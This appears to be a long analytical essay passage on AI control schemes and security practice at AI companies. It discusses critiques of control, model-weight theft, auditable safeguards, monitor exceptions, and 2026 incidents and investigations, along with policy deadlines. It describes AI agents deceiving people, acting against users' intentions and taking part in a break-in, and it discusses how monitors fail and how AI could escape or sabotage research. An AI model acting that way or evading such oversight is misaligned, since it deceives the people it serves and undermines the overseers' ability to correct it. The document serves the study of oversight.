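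Partial safeguards can also teach a company something, though people dispute who learns from them. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that control could make the world less likely to learn from medium-sized accidents. Kulveit expects that if an unaligned AI escaped, society would usually stop it, and the damage would frighten governments into acting. If a control scheme catches the AI first, the company may announce only that its safety systems worked as designed. Kulveit's example is aviation, where public regulation improved safety after people had died, even where the industry already knew about the problem.

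One reply is that the most dangerous acts wouldn't cause a visible accident. An AI might secretly sabotage safety research or run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company. A company that wasn't looking for this wouldn't catch it, and the public would get no warning. The person replying thought an AI would probably not escape and cause obvious damage until it had a plausible chance of taking over.

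The 2026 incidents partly support both views. The break-in at Hugging Face, a public accident, led to far more scrutiny than a quietly blocked attempt would have. But companies also published incidents they had found in their own records, including some the victims had never noticed. The best answer to Kulveit is probably to make companies report what their safeguards catch. In any case, learning from accidents is useful only if people survive them and can repair the damage, so partial safeguards lose this advantage where the harm is permanent.

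### A limit set by the AI's ability

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that even excellent security practice would fail against a system far more capable than its operators. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) gives two reasons. First, safety measures depend on "bottlenecks", such as the people who write the code, the regulators who set the rules and the devices that cut the power, and these can only be so reliable. Second, safety gets harder as it approaches perfection, just as hitting the innermost tenth of a dartboard's bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. A powerful system can do great damage without such precision.

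If they are right, security mindset is necessary for control but won't always be sufficient. A reviewer can't reject a harmful change that nobody alive could recognise as harmful, and a more careful reviewer, or one with more authority, wouldn't help.

Defenders of control mostly answer that they mean it for a limited period. John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) objects even to this limited use. Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes from later, stronger systems, and that the early ones would do harm mainly by producing poor research that convinces people they can handle the later ones. Shlegeris replies that control is a research direction, not a complete plan. Shlegeris thinks stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is important enough to deserve perhaps 20% of all safety research effort, and that control might reduce the risk even from "moderately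 superintelligent" systems.

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Let $p_1$ be the chance of catastrophe from early systems and $p_2$ the chance from later ones if the world gets that far. The chance of avoiding both is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose $p_1$ is 20% and $p_2$ is 60%, so the chance of avoiding both dangers is 32%. If control cuts $p_1$ to 5%, that chance rises to 38%. Taking the same 15 points off $p_2$ would raise it to 44%. With these invented numbers, Wentworth is right that the later danger matters more. But control's supporters hope that early systems will do research that lowers $p_2$ as well. That depends on whether people can judge the research.

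The limited period also has to end, because the risk accumulates. If a control scheme has a 1% chance of failing disastrously each month, the total risk is 11% after a year, 21% after two and 70% after ten. Someone at the company has to say when its systems have become too capable for the scheme, and colleagues have to listen. So the reply that control is temporary still depends on whether cautious people have any authority.

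### When a weak scheme does harm

A company may take more risks because it trusts its control scheme, which is what Sagan calls overcompensation. Cappelen and colleagues build an argument against safety measures from a story about a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she will fall further and may die. They argue that AI safety could work the same way if three things are true:

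- A serious failure is certain.
- We should expect worse results from the first failure if the AI is more powerful when it happens.
- Safety measures allow the AI to become more powerful before the first failure.

They offer this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion few people can accept. There are two ways to avoid the conclusion. Limits on access can make a failure less harmful as well as less likely, and failure isn't certain if the company stops using the scheme soon enough. However, both answers fail for a company that treats each month without an accident as permission to take more risk.

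In the discussion of his post, Kulveit compares control to a small dam that holds back ten-year floods but not fifty-year ones. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so a large flood does more damage. A reader objected that some people already live by the river, and that it would be wrong to refuse them a dam because others might behave unwisely.

Whether a control scheme does more good than harm depends on how much people overestimate it. Suppose a scheme actually prevents 80% of the harm from each risky task, and the company increases its risky work until it believes the total danger is back to where it was before the scheme.

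| Harm the company believes the scheme prevents | Increase in risky work | Actual danger compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | The same |
| 90% | 10 times | 2 times as great |
| 99% | 100 times | 20 times as great |

The table shows an extreme case, since most companies wouldn't use up all of their supposed safety in this way. But even a company that did would be no worse off if its estimate were accurate. The extra danger arises when a company overestimates how well the scheme works. A company that doesn't look for weaknesses is likely to overestimate by a lot, so false assurance is the strongest reason to think that control without security mindset could be worse than no control.

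### When thieves can take the lead away

A company that has found its weaknesses may still be unable to fix them if others can steal its models. *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2024) observes that a model capable enough to need control would be a tempting target for the hackers of powerful states. Braun thinks AI companies won't be able to stop them for several years. Thieves might run the model without any safeguards, and the original company's control scheme would then do nothing to prevent harm.

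Theft also leaves a company less time for safeguards. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals on a project that would take two years. Safeguards that add 25% to the time would use up the lead, but the company could still finish level with its rivals. If a rival steals the model, the lead disappears and the same safeguards put the company six months behind. One reply to Braun pointed out that this is true of any safety measure that takes time or money. Without good security, a company could slow down only if its rivals agreed to do the same or governments acted much more firmly.

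The reply also argued that control is worth having even after a theft. The company still needs honest work from its own copies of the model, perhaps more urgently than before, and needs to prevent them from gaining power inside the company. If the thief also has reason to fear the model, the two sides might agree to slow down and keep it contained. Braun accepted that the thief might want control for its own protection, but wouldn't rely much on that possibility.

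Protecting models seems at least to be a solvable problem. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that companies are doing too little but that the task, unlike alignment, needs no new fundamental science. Better protection could also encourage countries to race to build AI, according to *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*. Winning an AI race isn't worth much if rivals can easily steal the winner's model, so better security would make winning more valuable. The post calls this effect plausible and doesn't claim that better security would do more harm than good.

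## What strong security practice asks of an AI company

If a company's security mindset makes a difference, it should show up in habits that leave records. From those records, an auditor can find out whether a monitor was running on a particular night, who had the power to stop the work, and when anyone last used that power. An outsider can't measure the mindset itself, and the company may not be able to either.

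| Practice | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|
| A written safety story with a named owner for each assumption | The list, and the date when each owner last checked |
| Safeguards on by default | Every current exception, who approved it and when it ends |
| Security staff who can stop a run | The last run they stopped, and how managers reacted |
| Independent tests without warning | The results, including the embarrassing ones |
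| Alarms that people read | How long each alarm waited and what the reader decided |
| Rehearsed response | Timings from the last rehearsal |
| Blame-free reporting | Mistakes that staff reported themselves |

A company that shows the auditor no exceptions and no mistakes probably keeps poor records.

### Practices with evidence behind them

Nearly all the evidence comes from cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how much any practice lowers the risk. Real cases do at least support some practices.

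Outside testing is probably the best-supported practice. METR's *Updates*, a list of the evaluator's publications, includes two such tests from 2026. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. In the other, two people from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. Both tests found new weaknesses. The evidence that surprise matters comes instead from the Y-12 exercises, where guards did far better when they knew the plan of attack. A few senior people still have to know about a surprise test, so that nobody calls the police.

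METR (2026) described two of its own security incidents, which strengthened the case for reading alarms. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server. An attacker obtained a key to a model developer's service and used it for three weeks, running up about $600,000 in usage. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker reached nothing sensitive.

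METR's staff were used to heavy usage and odd, often meaningless error messages. The internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer had blocked for exceeding usage limits. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no large bill to alert staff. METR has since cut down on meaningless alerts and added spending alerts where it can.

A company can check whether its staff read alarms by planting harmless fakes among the real ones. If staff catch all $n$ fakes, the company can be 95% confident that the share they miss is no higher than

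$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Fakes planted, all caught | Share of alarms that staff might still miss |
|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to 10% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |

Testing reviewers with ten fake alarms proves very little. Even a test with 300 is informative only if the fakes look like real alarms, and it gives tired reviewers 300 more alarms to read.

The March incident is also a good argument for safe defaults. The researcher's app, largely written by AI, had a fault that silently disabled its login page, and the app then let everyone in. Engineers call this failing open. If the app had failed closed, it would have locked everyone out, including the researcher, who would have noticed quickly. The hacking tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran with safeguards off in 2026 also support safe defaults.

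As for the power to stop work, the UK AI Security Institute contained its runaway test within about an hour of the alarm, while OpenAI's test continued for two weeks after an alarm. METR also acted quickly in its second incident, in May. After a tip that hackers were targeting it, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data before it knew how serious the attack was.

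### Practices that are only plausible

Naming an owner for each assumption should help an AI company notice when one stops being true, though no study seems to have compared companies that do this with companies that don't. METR, for example, kept a database that was supposed to contain nothing from unreleased models, but some sensitive data got in by accident. At the same time, a bug in a public search tool made unpublished data accessible. METR took the tool down early in the May attack and restored it a few days later without spotting the bug, which an independent researcher then reported. METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited the bug.

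If one person had been responsible for confirming that the database held nothing sensitive, that person could have searched it before the tool went back up. The responsibility should belong to one person rather than a team, because two FBI task forces once each assumed that the other was watching Nidal Hasan's messages. Even so, someone with forty assumptions to confirm by Friday may mark them all confirmed without checking. The job also shouldn't go to someone whose project stops if the assumption turns out to be false.

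Rehearsals make sense. For example, OpenAI can only learn whether its 30-minute rule for severe alarms works at 3 a.m. on a Sunday by trying it then. But there is no public evidence yet on how much rehearsals help an AI company.

Blame-free reporting rests on the idea that the person who made a mistake is often the first to know about it. Airlines and hospitals have long collected reports of near-misses for this reason. But containing a breach can discourage people from reporting. When METR traced the March theft to its researcher's server, it immediately revoked all the researcher's access and later wiped their laptop. That was sensible, but a colleague with a mistake to report might see it as punishment. A company could explain beforehand that it does this to everyone in that situation, and restore access promptly.

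### A request to switch monitoring off

On a Friday, a team at an AI company is preparing to measure how well the newest model finds security flaws. The company's monitor tracks what agents do, sends alerts, and blocks anything that looks like hacking. In a trial run, it blocked so many legitimate steps that the score was meaningless, so the team asks to have the monitor turned off until Monday.

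If the request is handled badly, the team sends it in a chat message to an engineer who reports to the same manager. The only switch the engineer knows about turns off the monitor for the whole research network. The engineer uses that switch, and nobody records the change. On Monday the team is busy with its results, and everyone assumes that somebody else has turned the monitor back on. The next few weeks seem unusually quiet because the monitor is still off and raises no alerts.

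A company that handles the request well sends it to a security engineer outside the team's chain of command, who asks what the team needs to measure. Only blocking interferes with the test, because reading and alerting don't change the score. The engineer turns off blocking on the twelve test machines, sets it to come back automatically at nine on Monday, and leaves reading and alerting on. OpenAI could have separated blocking from reading and alerting in the same way in July.

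With blocking off, much more depends on the claim that the twelve machines can't reach the internet. The person responsible for that claim tries to connect from each machine and succeeds from two, through a server that supplies software updates. Fixing this takes until Saturday afternoon. The team complains about the lost day and then runs its test, while someone on duty reads the alerts and can stop the run without asking the team. If nobody had been free to do that, the test should have waited until Monday.

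The expiry time may be the most valuable part of an exception. If a company grants two open-ended exceptions a week and staff forget to reverse one in ten, then after a year about ten safeguards will be off that everyone believes are on. The record is also useful because it shows which requests recur. If teams make the same request every month, the company should build a version of the monitor that suits their tests, because otherwise staff will come to treat the exception as normal.

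### What these habits cost

The careful answer took one team most of a Saturday, and a company with fifty teams would lose much more time. METR tries to limit such losses by sorting its information into four levels and keeping the strictest barriers for the top two, so that researchers can work fairly freely with the rest. This is probably the right compromise, but both of METR's incidents began where the rules were looser.

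Pausing a run before investigating an alarm also means that every false alarm interrupts work. If 200 alarms a month each paused a run for half an hour, the company would lose 100 hours of computing, on top of the time people spent reviewing the alarms. It makes sense to pause first only for the most severe alarms, as OpenAI does.

People avoid rules that are too tiresome. SELinux, a set of Linux security tools, lets an administrator specify in great detail what each program may do. According to Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, almost nobody outside the military uses it because it is so annoying to set up. Companies that use anything of the kind tend to choose AppArmor, which has a weaker security model but is much easier to use.

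Strong security practices can also make colleagues suspicious of each other, which is hard to measure. An agent's logs include what people asked it to do, so a company that watches its agents closely also watches its staff. Someone who fails a surprise test may feel tricked. The company can probably reduce this suspicion by telling staff in advance who can read the logs and why, and by testing managers too.

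### Could trusted AI do the tedious part?

Much of this cost comes from human attention, and Buck Shlegeris argues in the same essay that AI could supply it far more cheaply. He is mainly concerned with dishonest employees and assumes the AI is trusted, meaning it isn't deliberately trying to defeat the security measures. The same methods could also guard against untrusted AIs.

In the simplest version, an AI reads every command an employee types before it runs. It blocks very suspicious commands and alerts a colleague, and it marks mildly suspicious ones for later review. This resembles requiring a second person's approval, except that it would be practical for every action. An AI could also investigate every odd event on the network, while people have time for only a few.

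A more drastic step would be to stop employees from typing commands at all. They would tell an administrator AI in plain English what they wanted, and it would write the command. Shlegeris hopes that it is harder to hide a subtle trick in an English request than in code. AI could also make something like SELinux practical by taking on the tedious work of writing a hundred lines of permissions for one small program, running the program, and working out which permission was missing.

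An employee might still fool the AI checker with a carefully worded request. Shlegeris replies that a spy who would need a hundred attempts is no threat if the company catches and fires them after the first. However, a spy can practise on public models at home, which an AI agent under constant watch can't do. The company can also keep the checker from seeing text that the suspect was free to compose. Shlegeris is "very unsure" whether all this would radically reduce security risk overall, but finds it plausible that insiders would find it much harder to copy out large amounts of data.

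The argument is persuasive about cost but weaker on where the trusted AI comes from, since a model clever enough to understand everything on a company's network may be one that nobody has shown to be aligned. Shlegeris raises the possibility that today's models are the most trusted we will ever have, but leaves open whether they are good enough for the job.

Experience with using AI to investigate security incidents is mixed so far. METR used AI agents to help establish how far its March intruder had got, and its outside security consultant separately confirmed the findings. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, although that model had played a small part in the break-in. One AI summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The investigators saw no evidence that this was intentional, but a misaligned model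 could have left out the same information on purpose.

### New software in a hurry

Trusted or not, AI may also write much of the software that security depends on, such as the program that decides which jobs run on which computers. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* describes a company with 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, each working at 30 times human speed. The figures come from the scenario *AI 2027*, and the essay calls its own arithmetic sloppy. The company can keep its old, well-tested software for separating jobs if the copies only use its computers, as human researchers do. But if they rewrite that software, they produce a lot of new code in which someone could find or hide a vulnerability.

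The company would have several reasons to let AI agents rewrite its code. Faster code saves money, and new networking hardware needs new code anyway. People also waste computing power for convenience, for example by giving each researcher a separate working environment. AI agents could coordinate more closely and share one machine, which would be more efficient but would make it harder to track what information had passed between them.

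Security concerns could make a company rush. If it fears that enemies know about holes in standard software, it may decide to replace everything, which the essay says AI company employees often propose. Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe* also predicts that software firms will use AI to help rewrite their code in more secure designs once AI tools for finding holes become common. It attributes the present holes to developers being in too much of a rush to sell. It says a secure design takes only a bit longer but has to be in place from the start.

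Both may be right, because a rewrite can remove old vulnerabilities if done carefully and add new ones if rushed. A company might not discover that it needs better security until it has no time to build it. Redwood Research remains unsure how much new software of this kind a company would need. A cautious company could do the rewriting now, while people can still review it, and avoid major changes when its agents are most capable and its staff are busiest.

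### Who can check

On 28 July 2026, METR called for outside investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work.

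METR proposes that investigators first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and consider whether the company's planned fix would remove that cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first report could give the public the basic facts sooner.

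The investigation METR got was much smaller. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk looked into the Hugging Face break-in. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused mostly on the week from 7 to 13 July, according to the statement beSpacific reprinted under the same title (2026). The statement also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

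The outside investigation was still worth doing. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which he thought lacked reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. But a company that can refuse investigators access can also give them only partial access. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had restricted what the investigators could see.

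Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They say no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and can work with groups like METR.

METR depends on the companies in other ways too. A model developer had donated the $600,000 of stolen credits, and METR showed several AI companies its account of the theft before publishing it, then made minor changes to the wording. METR would lose a lot if the companies stopped cooperating. That doesn't mean it softens its findings, and its reports have embarrassed the companies more than once.

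Outside auditors also create a security problem, because each one with access to unreleased models gives attackers another place to steal that access. The hackers who targeted METR in May may have been looking for access to the most advanced models, some of which METR can use before release.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also need people inside the company who can talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

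OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company also described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

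The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was drawing up its policies as the work went along. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He regarded that communication as his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning easy to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed. All three deny leaking a story about a new OpenAI model to the press.

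Wang's case was about an executive's email, which she could read because she had helped with recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and it never did. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that is accurate, OpenAI broke the rule of least privilege and then dismissed the person who reported the accidental access. But OpenAI hasn't published its version, and the people who wrote the letter have an obvious interest in the matter.

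AI companies have good reasons to control sensitive information. METR itself uses strict internal barriers to protect what companies tell it. The two accounts differ most on whether the rules were clear. To judge that, outsiders would need to see both the policies in force in September and the messages in question. The dismissals did not visibly end OpenAI's work with METR. METR published its test of the company's monitoring on 22 October, though it may have done the testing earlier.

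Whoever is right, employees who can't tell what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to do, and the easiest way to be careful is to say less. The letter warns of this, though nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff now report fewer problems. It asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could enforce them without anyone suspecting another motive.

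### What the White House dates require

The US government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an AI accord with the White House in September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, gives the White House's wording. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

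By the same January date, the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance, which is weaker language than they accepted for the other steps. The whole accord is nonbinding, according to the report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company could miss every date without breaking the law. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

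The dates are still useful, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. It will be harder to find out what the auditor was allowed to see. A company that hires its own auditor and measures itself against its own standards could meet every deadline without learning much about its weaknesses.

Congress could go further. In July, Reuters (2026) reported that six House members from both parties had proposed a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. A separate proposal would let federal authorities halt AI models. Companies couldn't opt out of compulsory audits, but a company that knew the date and subject of its audit well in advance could prepare for it, much as the guards at Y-12 prepared for their exercises.
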